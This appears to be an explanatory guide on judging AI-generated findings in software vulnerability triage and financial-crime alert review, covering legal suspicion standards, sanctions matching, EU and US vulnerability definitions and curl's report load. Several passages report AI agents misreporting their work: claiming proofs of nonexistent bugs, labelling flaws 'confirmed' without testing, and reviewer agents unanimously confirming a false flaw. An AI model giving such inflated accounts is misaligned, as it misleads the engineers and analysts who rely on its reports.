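# Telling plausible AI outputs from actionable findings in compliance work, and deciding who owns the judgement

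## What counts as a finding in security testing and financial-crime monitoring

Security testing is the search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Financial-crime monitoring, done mostly by banks and payment firms, is the search for customers and transactions that may involve money laundering, fraud, terrorist financing or a breach of sanctions. In both fields, software flags far more than a team can act on, and people sort through the results. Language models now do part of the flagging and sorting, and they write up the results in prose. A write-up might name a flaw, its place in the code and its severity, or explain why a customer's payments resemble laundering. Someone at the firm then has to decide whether the write-up justifies a patch, a report to the authorities, a blocked account or no action.

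People use "finding" for both tested and untested claims, so it helps to use three narrower terms. A *candidate* is an unchecked model output that reports a flaw or suspicious conduct. Anthropic (2026) uses the word in nearly the same way on the public dashboard of its programme for finding flaws in open-source software, where it covers every distinct crash or hypothesis that its Claude models produce before triage. Triage means sorting items into those to close, those to investigate and those to act on at once. A *valid finding* is a candidate whose factual claim someone has checked and found true, whether or not anyone should act on it. An *actionable finding* is a valid finding that meets the firm's written test and calls for a specific step, such as a fix, a report or a block.

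### From code scan to fix

Software security testing starts with a scan. Older scanners match source code against expert-written rules, while fuzzers feed a running program malformed inputs until something crashes. A language-model agent instead forms a hypothesis about a flaw, picks a tool to test it (searching files, following data through the program, running code) and revises the hypothesis based on the result, as *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes. It then reports a candidate finding, naming the type of flaw, the lines involved and the vulnerable path through the code.

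Next, a person or another program checks the flaw by trying to trigger it, usually with a proof of concept (a script, command sequence or crafted input that demonstrates the defect). If the check confirms the flaw, the team rates its severity and reports it to the code's maintainers, who may be the firm's own developers or an outside project. The maintainers write and release a patch, and the firm installs it. Reports to outside projects normally stay private, under embargo, until a fix is ready.

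### From alert to report

A bank runs two main kinds of screening. Transaction monitoring compares payments with fixed rules, or with the customer's own history and that of similar customers. Name screening compares customers and payees with sanctions lists and other watchlists. Either system can raise an *alert*, a notice that a transaction, customer or name needs review.

US bank examiners work from a manual published by the FFIEC, their coordinating council. Its chapter on suspicious activity, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, divides the bank's job into five parts: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, completing and filing the report, and monitoring activity that continues. In practice, a first-level analyst closes or escalates each alert. An alert or group of alerts that goes to full investigation becomes a *case*. The investigator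 gathers identity documents, account history, counterparties, log-in data and earlier alerts, then writes a conclusion and usually a recommendation. One person or a committee makes the final decision on whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which the bank must do when the legal threshold of suspicion is met. The bank should record its reasons either way.

### Where AI enters

Models now take part in finding, ranking, summarising and closing, though not to the same degree in the two fields.

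AI is furthest along at finding problems in software. *Hardening JavaScript Programs* cites a success rate of 84.5% for the coding agent Claude Code, running the GLM-5.3 model, on CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce real vulnerabilities in source repositories. Banks have used statistical models to monitor for financial crime for years, and the Wolfsberg Group (2025), an association of large international banks, observes that institutions are adding more AI to that work as the cost of AI falls.

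Ranking means deciding which flags deserve attention first. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) compares agents that filter false alarms out of code-scanner results. In banking, Lee's *Teaching Machines to Spot What Matters* (2025) describes models that learn from analysts' past decisions and lower the scores of alerts resembling those the analysts dismissed. Lee, a compliance consultant, writes as an advocate of the technology.

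Banks report the largest savings from summarising. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The banking-software company FIS sells an anti-money-laundering (AML) agent that assembles the records, links each statement to its source and recommends an outcome. An analyst must confirm the outcome before any case closes (The Paypers, 2026, *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks*). The bank that helped design the agent expects it to cut first-level review time by more than 90%, but nobody has yet published a measurement from live use.

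Closing is the most consequential of these uses, because after a mistake there may be no one still looking. Starling Bank in the UK has an agent that investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) notes that the bank has not disclosed how far people review those decisions. It is therefore unclear from outside whether this is auto-closure, meaning that software closes an alert without anyone looking at it. A similar case in software testing is *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that tries to prove or reject bug reports by running code. It discards a report without further processing when the agent assigned to write the proof abandons the attempt.

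### Four questions that people run together

A manager who asks whether an AI output is "real" may be asking whether the claim is true, whether it meets the firm's threshold, whether it is new, or whether someone should act on it. A true claim can still fail any of the other three tests.

In an invented example, a model reports that an image library in a payroll company's web application corrupts memory when it opens a malformed TIFF file. An engineer builds such a file and the library crashes on it, so the candidate is now a valid finding. The company's written test for an urgent fix requires reachability, which means that an attacker's input can get to the flawed code in the system as the company runs it. This bug fails that test because the application rejects every upload that is not a PNG before the library opens it. The library's maintainers should still repair the bug, but the payroll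 company can wait for its next routine update.

Suppose a bank's monitoring model flags a retired teacher whose account normally receives a pension of £1,900 a month. On Monday £240,000 arrives, and by Thursday £225,000 has gone to a law firm. The model's summary describes "rapid movement of funds consistent with layering", the stage of laundering in which criminals move money around to hide its origin. Every figure is correct, but the analyst opens the file, finds a solicitor's letter about a late sister's estate and a contract for a flat, and closes the alert. The FFIEC manual lists inheritances, gifts and property sales among the legitimate events that trigger monitoring systems, and it does not treat a flag alone as the detection of suspicious activity.

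The teacher's alert also shows the limit of the first question in financial work. An analyst can check amounts, dates and counterparties against the bank's records, but "consistent with layering" is a judgement about what those facts mean, and it belongs with the threshold. Software reports similarly attach a judgement, the severity label, to a factual claim. Anthropic's dashboard keeps separate ratings from Claude, the outside security firm that reviews the finding and the project's maintainer. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), a single researcher's account of hunting bugs with AI agents, reports that hostile review lowered the severity score in eight of nine cases. If its score is inflated, a real flaw can cross a threshold it should not have met.

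Newness matters in different ways in the two fields. Anthropic had to lower three of its published totals in November 2026, partly because many reported findings duplicated others of its own. Duplication did not make those findings any less true, but they needed no second patch. A duplicate can still be informative. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) notes that several groups using language models reported the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo. He concludes that developers should assume attackers already know about any flaw found with a public model, and should patch it quickly in the open. This is one contributor's argument, based on a single episode. A bank may need to report activity again if it continues, so a previous report is a weaker reason to close the matter than it would be for a bug.

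*Ulysses* (2026), a paper on generating proofs for flaws in web software, estimates from a sample that about half of published advisories came without a proof of exploit. A developer who reads such an advisory learns that somebody reported a flaw, but not whether an attacker could use it against the developer's own deployment. More valid findings also do not necessarily mean more emergencies. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm VulnCheck, which found that attackers were no more or less likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws than other flaws during the first half of 2026.

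A report can fail the first test for a finding and still lead to a useful change. In the *AnyPoC* project, developers classed two reported bugs as intended behaviour, but the reports led them to rewrite their documentation.

### Why a detailed output is weak evidence of its own truth

When a person writes a bug report with file names, line numbers and a worked attack path, the detail suggests that they investigated, because it takes effort to produce. A language model can produce such detail easily, because it generates text that plausibly follows from its instructions and training material. It can also produce a technical explanation, a severity label and the word "confirmed" whether or not any test took place.

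Parts of such a report may well be accurate, which makes it harder to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues describe a candidate finding about Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, which claimed that a particular memory-copying call had undefined behaviour under the rules of the Rust language. The call was there, with the parameters the report gave, but the rule had changed between two versions of the Rust documentation, and the alleged flaw did not exist. In *Sifting the Noise*, a model flagged a database query as open to attack because a value from a browser cookie *could* flow into it. The program used either the cookie value or a harmless constant, depending on whether 7 × 18 + 106 exceeds 200. It always does, so the cookie value never reaches the query.

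Asking a model to check the report does not by itself solve the problem. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report under review can bias an AI judge, and that invented claims are hard to spot without going back to the code. Zhao and colleagues measured a related problem by giving two coding agents 96 false bug reports, half from a model and half from human users, and asking for either a working proof of the bug or a statement that none was possible. Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the reports and Codex failed to reject 85%, nearly always because the agent claimed to have a proof. The researchers disallowed, among other things, stand-alone programs that only imitated the software. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which have newer successors, so the percentages should not be read as current. Reviewers still need to keep in mind that a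 false finding can come with what looks like a test.

Agreement among several models can also mislead. Agarwal set more than 80 agents to work on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed a "padding oracle", a weakness that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching how the program responds. The finding was given a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. A separate agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases. The responses that would have differed if the flaw existed were identical, so the flaw was not there. The reviewers had all made the same wrong assumption about what a correctly padded message reveals.

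Financial outputs can rarely be tested that decisively, but running the same input several times is a crude check. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports McKinsey's finding that, in the weakest of a set of evaluations, about one run in four returned a different answer to the same input. This is a second-hand figure from a consultancy, and a system can also repeat the same wrong answer. Even so, a reader who sees only one run gets a confident explanation and cannot tell whether the next run would have given a different answer.

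### Precision, recall and base rate

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real cases, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the system flags. The *base rate* is the share of all screened items that are real cases. When real cases are rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms, because a small error rate on the many harmless items can produce more flags than the real cases do.

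Published figures often describe precision under other names. Lee puts the "false positive rate" of compliance alerts as high as 95% at some institutions, meaning the share of alerts that come to nothing. Statisticians use that phrase for the share of harmless items that a system wrongly flags, which is much smaller when most customers are honest. Lee's figure describes low precision, and it counts an alert as false because an analyst dismissed it, which does not prove the customer innocent. Anthropic's "true positive rate" is also precision, although statisticians normally use that name for recall. It is the share of findings that outside firms reviewed and confirmed as real, including duplicates and findings the maintainers chose not to fix.

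Low recall is much easier to miss than low precision, which produces false alarms that somebody has to read. The load of AI-written submissions led the curl project to close its bug bounty. Low recall is illustrated by a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, which Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected, arguing that triggering it would take a 174-megabyte file. Agarwal overrode them, an agent with a different assignment found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the flaw now has a public identifier. Agarwal acknowledges that his method does not measure how many other real flaws it has rejected.

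### What each field can find out afterwards

A software team can often settle the first question by experiment. *Ulysses* calls a proof of exploitability the strongest evidence for a vulnerability, and anyone with the same version of the program can rerun it. A valid proof establishes the flaw, but a failed attempt does not rule one out, because the tester may have lacked the right configuration or hardware. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to prove that a bug is absent.

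A bank cannot run a comparable experiment. It files a report, and law enforcement takes over the investigation. The FFIEC manual does not require the bank to confirm the underlying crime, and it describes the decision to file as "an inherently subjective judgment". None of the manual's five parts provides for telling the bank the outcome, so it seldom learns whether a customer it reported was guilty. The bank may receive a subpoena or a police request to keep an account open, but these show only that investigators are interested. The *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity* (2024), from the Wolfsberg Group of banks, holds that the growing volume of reports is not bringing proportionate results against financial crime.

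Because of this difference, a security team can grade its tool against flaws it has reproduced, while a bank that trains a model on closed and escalated alerts, as Lee recommends, is mostly grading it against its analysts' earlier opinions. If those analysts routinely dismissed a kind of laundering they did not recognise, the model will learn to dismiss it too.

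## Deciding in advance what a finding must show

A firm can guard against inheriting its analysts' old mistakes by writing a short test before the tool runs. The test sets out what an output must show before anyone patches, reports or blocks. Some of the wording comes from the law, which covers suspicion in far more detail than software, and the firm has to decide the rest.

### Writing the test before the tool runs

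The people who will act on a finding should start with the action, such as an emergency patch or a report to the authorities, and list the facts that would justify it. For each fact, they note the evidence they will accept, such as a rerun on the firm's own version of the program or a match with account records. They then test the draft list on a few dozen old cases whose outcomes the firm knows, including some that looked alarming and came to nothing. If two reviewers working separately keep reaching different answers, the wording needs more work. The firm dates the final version and names the person who may change it before switching on the tool.

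A team that waits for the first batch of outputs before deciding what a finding must show will probably use the most convincing outputs as its examples of a good finding. The test will then list features those outputs share, such as a line number, a named type of attack or a paragraph about layering, which a language model supplies whether or not its claim is true. Workload also distorts a test written late. If 4,000 alerts arrive and the team can investigate 400, someone will look for the cut-off that leaves 400, and that cut-off will later appear in the procedures as a measure of risk.

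The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, concluded in its *Consent Order* (2024) against Bank of America that the bank lacked appropriate thresholds for turning alerts into cases and had too few resources to investigate them. The bank neither admitted nor denied this, and the order does not establish that the lack of resources caused the poor thresholds. The order requires the bank to write standards for handling each type of alert and give them to the staff concerned. The bank must also document how it sets and adjusts its thresholds, test them periodically, and record the key facts behind each decision not to file a report.

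A firm can still change its test after seeing results, since first drafts are often wrong. It should record the date of the change and the reason for it, and recheck items that were closed under the old wording.

### What the law means by suspicion

The US test is in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the online text of federal rule 31 CFR 1020.320. It covers completed and attempted transactions that involve or add up to at least $5,000. A bank must report one if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

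- The transaction involves money from crime, or someone intends it to disguise such money.
- Someone designed it to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-laundering law.
- It has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

Monitoring models are mostly good at spotting out-of-character behaviour, which meets only part of the last ground. Someone still has to examine the background and possible purpose of the transaction. The retired teacher's £240,000 was out of character, but her sister's estate explained it.

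In the UK, under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, it can be a crime for a person in a regulated business, such as a bank, not to disclose money laundering when that person "knows or suspects", or "has reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting", that someone else is doing it. The information must have come through the business, and it must identify the launderer or the whereabouts of the property, or be likely to help do so. The section sets no minimum sum. Staff usually disclose to a nominated officer appointed by the firm. Section 331 applies the same two standards to that officer, who must decide whether to disclose to the National Crime Agency.

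Lawyers call actual suspicion a subjective standard because it depends on what the person thought. Reasonable grounds are an objective standard, which depends on what a reasonable person in that position would think, given the information. The Act's official *Commentary on Sections* (2002) describes the objective standard as a "negligence test", since someone can commit the offence without suspecting anything. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase in prosecutions* (Kingsley Napley, 2021) reported that new guidance allowed prosecutors to bring charges under section 330 without enough evidence that anyone had planned or carried out money laundering. Such prosecutions had been rare until then.

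The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Da Silva* (2006) is the leading explanation of what it means to suspect something. Hilda Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and submitted time sheets for "ghost workers", whose wages went into her bank accounts. The trial judge told the jury that "any inkling or fleeting thought" that the money might be criminal was enough to convict her of helping him keep it. The appeal judges held instead that a person must think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist, and that a vague feeling of unease is not enough. But they declined to require that the suspicion be clear, firmly grounded or reasonable. They upheld the conviction because they considered it safe despite the trial judge's error.

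The judges added a possible qualification that matters for alert review. If someone suspects a crime but, on further thought, honestly dismisses the idea because the evidence points the other way, a jury might need to hear that the suspicion must be settled. Da Silva's case arose under an older statute, but the judges noted that the 2002 Act uses the same word. The court's civil division adopted their definition for that Act later in 2006, in *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank*.

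On this definition, a suspicion requires a person to consider the facts and think that crime is a real possibility, so a monitoring model's score of 0.91 is not a suspicion. But once the facts the model gathered reach an analyst, they can amount to reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if the analyst suspects nothing.

Both countries' rules resemble Recommendation 20 of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under the recommendation, the law should require financial institutions to report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime or relate to terrorist financing. Its interpretive note applies this duty to attempted transactions and to transactions of any amount, so the American $5,000 minimum does not meet the standard.

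### One account under both standards

In an invented example, a car-wash company in Leeds told its bank to expect about £60,000 in cash a year. Over six weeks it pays in £29,400, about four times the expected rate, in 31 deposits at four branches. It transfers each deposit the next day to a company that opened its account two months ago. The bank's AI summary describes the pattern as "consistent with seasonal trade", although deposits were flat throughout the previous year.

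An analyst who thinks the cash may well come from drug sales has an actual suspicion and must disclose it. A hurried colleague who accepts the summary and never thinks of crime has no actual suspicion, but the same records probably give reasonable grounds for one. That colleague could commit the offence by closing the case.

Suppose the file also contains leases for three new sites and invoices showing that the recipient sells car-wash equipment. An analyst who had suspected laundering could honestly dismiss that suspicion, and the objective grounds for it would be much weaker too.

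A UK bank might use this written test for sending a case to its nominated officer:

1. An analyst has checked the amounts, dates and parties against the bank's own records.
2. The analyst has searched the customer's file for an ordinary explanation and noted which facts it leaves unexplained.
3. If the analyst thinks there is a more than fanciful possibility of laundering, the case goes to the officer, even if the evidence is thin.
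4. If the analyst does not think so, a second analyst reads the records without the AI summary. The case goes to the officer if the second analyst finds reasonable grounds for suspicion.
5. The analyst records the facts behind the decision. The model's score and wording do not count as facts about the customer.

Without the leases and invoices, the car-wash case passes the first check, and the second check turns up no explanation. The hurried analyst sees nothing suspicious. The second analyst, who has not read the phrase about seasonal trade, sees four times the expected cash going straight to a new company and sends the case on. Having a second analyst read every case the first would close is expensive, so the bank would probably do this for cases rather than for every raw alert.

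The test does not require "strong evidence", because an analyst who waited for it could break the law. A court must consider whether a defendant followed relevant Treasury-approved guidance, but a bank's internal procedure does not have that status.

### Confirming a sanctions match

In sanctions screening, a firm needs to know whether its customer or payee is the person, company or ship on the list. An innocent reason for the payment does not change the answer. In the US, a firm can face a civil penalty for dealing with a sanctioned party even if it did not know who the party was.

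The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, publishes steps for checking a possible match. The firm confirms which list produced the hit, checks that the two names belong to the same kind of thing, since a person and a ship can share a name, and compares the full names. It then compares the rest of the list entry with its own records, including date of birth, nationality, address and known aliases. If the firm lacks those details, it has to obtain them before ruling out the match. Several similarities or exact matches are a reason to call OFAC.

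A screening model may report that two names are 94% similar, but that score measures only spelling. In an invented example, a customer called Daniel Ortega Ruiz, born in Seville in 1994, has the same name as a man on a sanctions list who was born in Caracas in 1961. If reliable documents confirm the customer's details, he is not the listed man, even though the names are identical. A model that compares only names can also miss a true match, because OFAC treats a company as blocked when sanctioned parties together own at least 50% of it, even if the company itself is not listed. A written test therefore needs one line on identity and another on ownership.

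### Vulnerable, exploitable and actively exploited

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An *exploitable vulnerability* is one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". An *actively exploited vulnerability* is one for which there is "reliable evidence" that an attacker has used it against a system without the owner's permission.

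A crash on an engineer's laptop may be enough to establish a vulnerability. To show that the vulnerability is exploitable, the engineer would need to make the attack work in a realistic installation, with normal privileges and the usual protections on. Active exploitation means that an attacker has already exploited the vulnerability, so laboratory work cannot establish it. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* lists sources that could reveal it, including customer reports, threat intelligence and the manufacturer's monitoring.

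These definitions carry different duties for manufacturers. From December 2027, manufacturers must sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" where their risk assessment makes that requirement applicable. They have had to notify the authorities of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The Act's preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith testing from mandatory notification. A manufacturer whose AI tool finds a serious flaw therefore has no duty to notify under this rule unless there is also evidence of an attack.

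According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the Commission's final guidance a manufacturer must report an actively exploited flaw in a third-party component only if the flaw is exploitable in the manufacturer's own product and attackers have exploited it there. Otherwise, the manufacturer must still deal with the flaw and tell the component's maintainer. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects market surveillance authorities to look to it for a consistent reading of the rules.

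*Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the EU term with the US term "known exploited vulnerabilities", which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists in a public catalogue. A catalogue entry is a good reason to patch quickly. It shows that attackers have used the flaw somewhere, but not necessarily in a particular manufacturer's product.

### Threat models, severity scores and SSVC

A project's *threat model* states which attackers the project tries to stop and what it assumes they already control. Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser, and its security policy treats that code as trusted and data from network connections as untrusted. A report that a malicious script can delete files therefore describes normal behaviour, but a report that a network message can crash the program may reveal a vulnerability.

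A firm also needs its own threat model, because its use of a program may break the project's assumptions. If it runs scripts uploaded by customers in Node.js without isolation, those customers can attack its servers. The Node.js project is unlikely to issue a patch, since its software is working as intended, so the firm has to change its design.

Many teams rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score, which most published advisories give, reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, assuming a reasonable worst case. It is the same for everyone who runs the software, and it leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw, whether a particular firm has exposed the affected system, and what that firm uses the system for. A 9.8 flaw on an isolated test machine can wait longer than a 6.5 flaw that attackers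 are already using against a payroll portal. CVSS has optional measures for threats and local conditions, but somebody has to fill them in.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which it first published in 2019. SSVC uses a decision tree. A firm deciding how quickly to patch follows branches such as these:

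- **Exploitation:** no evidence of attacks or a public proof of concept, a public proof of concept, or active attacks.
- **Exposure:** how easily an attacker can reach the system, from small through controlled to open.
- **Impact:** the harm to people's safety and to the organisation's essential work.

The current version for firms that install patches also has a branch for whether attackers can automate the attack. Each path ends in a decision: defer, fix on schedule, fix out of cycle or fix immediately. Reviewers who disagree can see the branch where they differ, which is difficult when they are arguing over whether a flaw should score 7.2 or 8.1.

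In SSVC's exploitation branch, a new flaw starts in the lowest category even if the firm has privately built a working attack, because nobody has published one. Bachmeyer argues that attackers may already know about anything a public model can find, which would justify placing AI-found flaws one category higher. That would be the firm's own policy rather than part of SSVC, and the firm should add it to the written test before the first result arrives.

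### A software flaw put through a written test

Suppose a delivery company runs a customer portal and has an AI agent scan the code. The company's test for fixing a flaw within seven days, outside its normal release cycle, has six lines:

1. An engineer has reproduced the effect on the version the company runs.
2. The attack needs no more access than an outsider or an ordinary customer has.
3. The attacker's input reaches the flawed code in the live configuration.
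4. The attack exposes, changes or blocks something on the company's list of protected data and services.
5. If there is evidence of active attacks, the deadline becomes the same day.
6. A flaw that passes only the first line waits for the next routine release. If evidence is missing on any line, a named engineer has two days to look for it.

The agent reports that a customer can download another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address, and it rates the flaw's severity at 9.1. An engineer logs in to a test account on a copy of the portal and downloads an invoice belonging to a second test account. An ordinary customer could do the same, and the live system has no extra check that would block the request. The invoices contain home addresses and bank details, both on the protected list. Three months of server logs show no sign that anyone has tried it. The company has seven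 days to fix the flaw, and the deadline would be the same if the agent had scored it 5.0.

The same scan gives a score of 9.8 to a page where administrators can upload a template that runs commands on the server. The engineer reproduces this too, but the company's administrators already have full control of that server, so the finding fails the second line and the fix goes into the next routine release. The company would need to reconsider that decision if it later gave outside contractors administrator accounts on the portal.

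### Choosing how high to set the bar

Requiring less evidence for a finding catches more real cases but produces more work. In banking, it also encourages defensive reporting, where a bank files reports mainly to protect itself. The Wolfsberg Group's statement on monitoring describes banks reporting whenever they see a warning sign and cannot fully verify that the activity is legitimate. This gradually changes the test from whether the bank suspects a crime to whether it can rule one out. The group doubts that such reports help investigators and warns that their volume can exceed what the authorities can process.

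The incentives favour this kind of reporting. The eCFR text protects a US bank from liability to its customers for filing a report, but the bank may break the law if it fails to file a required one. A language model that drafts the report in seconds could make over-reporting even easier.

The Wolfsberg Group also criticises the principle of "no SAR left behind", under which a new monitoring system must catch everything the old one reported. It argues that giving up some of those cases may help a system find more valuable ones. The argument is plausible, but the group represents the banks that pay for the monitoring, and its statement includes no estimate of how many useful reports would be lost. A bank that relies on this argument should examine the cases it would lose before it adopts a stricter standard.

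A higher standard of evidence saves time but means missing more real problems. A software team that accepts only reports with a working exploit will reject some real flaws that are hard to trigger, like the one in lcms2. With a lower standard, the volunteers who maintain free software have to read more reports, and curl has raised its standard for low-severity flaws. How serious each kind of error is depends on the firm, but the law limits how far a firm can change its standard.

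| Decision | What the law fixes | What the firm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting suspicious activity | The meaning of suspicion, the objective standard and, in the US, the $5,000 floor | Which patterns raise alerts, when an alert becomes a case, and how to investigate and record it |
| Acting on a sanctions match | Who is on the list and which ownership rules apply | How similar two names must be to raise an alert, and which documents settle identity |
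| Handling flaws in products sold in the EU | The definitions of exploitable and actively exploited, and the duty to fix flaws "without delay" in relation to the risk | How to test for realistic conditions, and which fixes come first |
| Patching systems the firm only uses | Little under the Cyber Resilience Act, which mainly binds manufacturers, though other rules and contracts may apply | Most of the test, including its threat model and deadlines |

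The firm has much more freedom to decide what it investigates than what it must report. A bank can raise the alert threshold for a pattern that has produced nothing useful for years, provided it documents the reason and checks what it would miss. But it cannot tell an analyst who already suspects laundering to wait for proof before reporting it.

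## Checking a reported software vulnerability

Once a firm has a written test, an engineer has to apply it to each report. The engineer reproduces the fault on a specific version of the software, then checks whether it crosses a security boundary and whether an attacker could reach it in the firm's own deployment. Next, the engineer searches for duplicates and reassesses the severity. The firm then fixes the flaw, mitigates it, accepts it or closes the report with a reason.

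Some of the fullest public evidence on this work comes from curl, an open-source program and library for transferring data over networks. Curl has more than twenty billion installations, and its maintainers publish every vulnerability report after dealing with it, even if they reject it.

### What curl's maintainers have received

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg announced that payments would stop on 31 January 2026, in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". He had complained for months about junk submissions.

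By April the junk reports had largely stopped, but the maintainers had more work. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all showed signs of AI use, and the maintainers were confirming 15–16% as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI tools became common. Many of the others described real bugs that did not affect security. Curl's decision to end payments may have helped, but it cannot explain the same trend at 27 other projects, whose maintainers described it to Stenberg in an informal poll. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026).

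That month curl also received a report from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use at the time. Someone with access had run it on 178,000 lines of curl's code. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team judged the fifth to be an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false. The model was much better at finding defects than at judging which ones mattered for security.

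### Reproduce the fault on a fixed version

The engineer first records the release or commit (a saved state of the source code), build options, operating system and settings that the claim concerns. Two people who skip this step can test different programs and reach opposite answers, each correct for the program tested. The engineer then runs the test case on the version named in the report and on the version the firm uses. Running a harmless input as well helps to show whether the reported flaw causes the effect.

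Suppose an insurer's claims system uses curl's library, libcurl, to collect photographs from repair garages. An AI tool reports that a hostile server can make libcurl write past the end of a block of memory while handling a reply in FTP, a file-transfer protocol. It rates the flaw critical. On an isolated machine, an engineer builds the version of libcurl that the insurer uses, runs it under a memory checker and connects it to a test server. The checker reports an invalid write at the place the tool named when the server sends a hostile reply, but not when it sends a normal one.

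The reproduction step is complete when someone other than the reporter has produced the claimed effect in the real program and a colleague can repeat the test from the notes. The engineer does not need to build a working attack.

A good report makes a vulnerability quick to check. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches led Mozilla's engineers to trust the reports Anthropic sent them. For findings in its open-source programme, Anthropic records the target commit, the steps to reproduce the fault and a digital fingerprint of the proof of concept (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The fingerprint lets a reader check later that nobody has replaced the proof.

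When a report calls a flaw "confirmed", the engineer should find out how it was checked. In the May scan of curl, the model re-read the source code for each candidate flaw before recording it. Reading the code can catch an invented function or a misquoted line, but it doesn't test the reader's assumptions about how the program behaves.

A test can also succeed for the wrong reason, for example by running a stand-alone imitation of the software or a copy with a safety check removed. Some changes to the program are legitimate if they match the threat model. Firefox displays web pages in a restricted process, called a sandbox, so that an attacker who takes over that process still cannot control the rest of the browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a model looking for ways out of the sandbox may alter Firefox's code, provided the altered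 code runs only inside the sandbox. The test assumes that the attacker already controls the sandboxed process. Making the same change in the privileged part of the browser would invalidate the result.

### Why a failed reproduction proves little

A test that doesn't trigger a reported fault shows only that the fault didn't occur under those conditions. Mozilla's published sample of bugs includes several that an ordinary test would have missed. One depended on two processes acting in a particular order, and the test case had to widen the gap between them to trigger the error. Another needed a simulated malicious name server, and a third needed a simulated user choosing a colour. Two of the flaws had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years.

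The range of possible conditions is also much larger than any one laptop can cover. curl runs on more than 110 operating systems and 28 types of processor. Stenberg says one strength of AI analysers is that they can examine code for platforms and configurations on which curl's developers cannot run their other tools. Maintainers will also find results hardest to repeat in those cases.

The firm's records should list "not reproduced" and "false" as separate outcomes. To call a claim false, the engineer needs a positive reason, such as a check earlier in the program that always rejects the input, or documentation showing that the supposed rule does not exist. Without one, the engineer records the versions and conditions tried, asks the reporter for what is missing, and sets a time limit. A firm cannot investigate every vague claim indefinitely, and may close one after two days for lack of evidence.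 If a better test case arrives later, the engineer can resume from the notes.

### Ask whether it crosses a security boundary

A security boundary separates what an attacker already controls from what the software is supposed to protect. To show that a bug crosses this boundary, the engineer identifies the attacker, what the attacker can already do, and what more the bug lets them do. If the attacker gains nothing new, the bug is not a vulnerability, though it may still deserve a fix.

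The four claims that curl's team rejected in the May scan failed here. curl's disclosure policy lists types of problem that its maintainers do not normally treat as vulnerabilities:

- An application uses the library in a way that the documentation does not support.
- A malicious server makes curl crash, with no worse effect. Such a server could already stall the transfer or send enormous amounts of data.
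- The attack works only for someone who already has enough access to the user's machine to do worse.
- The flaw exists only in unreleased, experimental or test code.
- Nobody could carry out the attack in practice on existing hardware.

Several entries are open to interpretation. The maintainers may treat a crash as a security problem in special circumstances, or a memory leak if it is large or exposes sensitive data. On a Friday afternoon in April 2026, curl's lead developer, Stenberg, confirmed a vulnerability, then withdrew the confirmation later that afternoon and called it "just a bug", as he describes in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. A firm should expect some of its own verdicts to change too.

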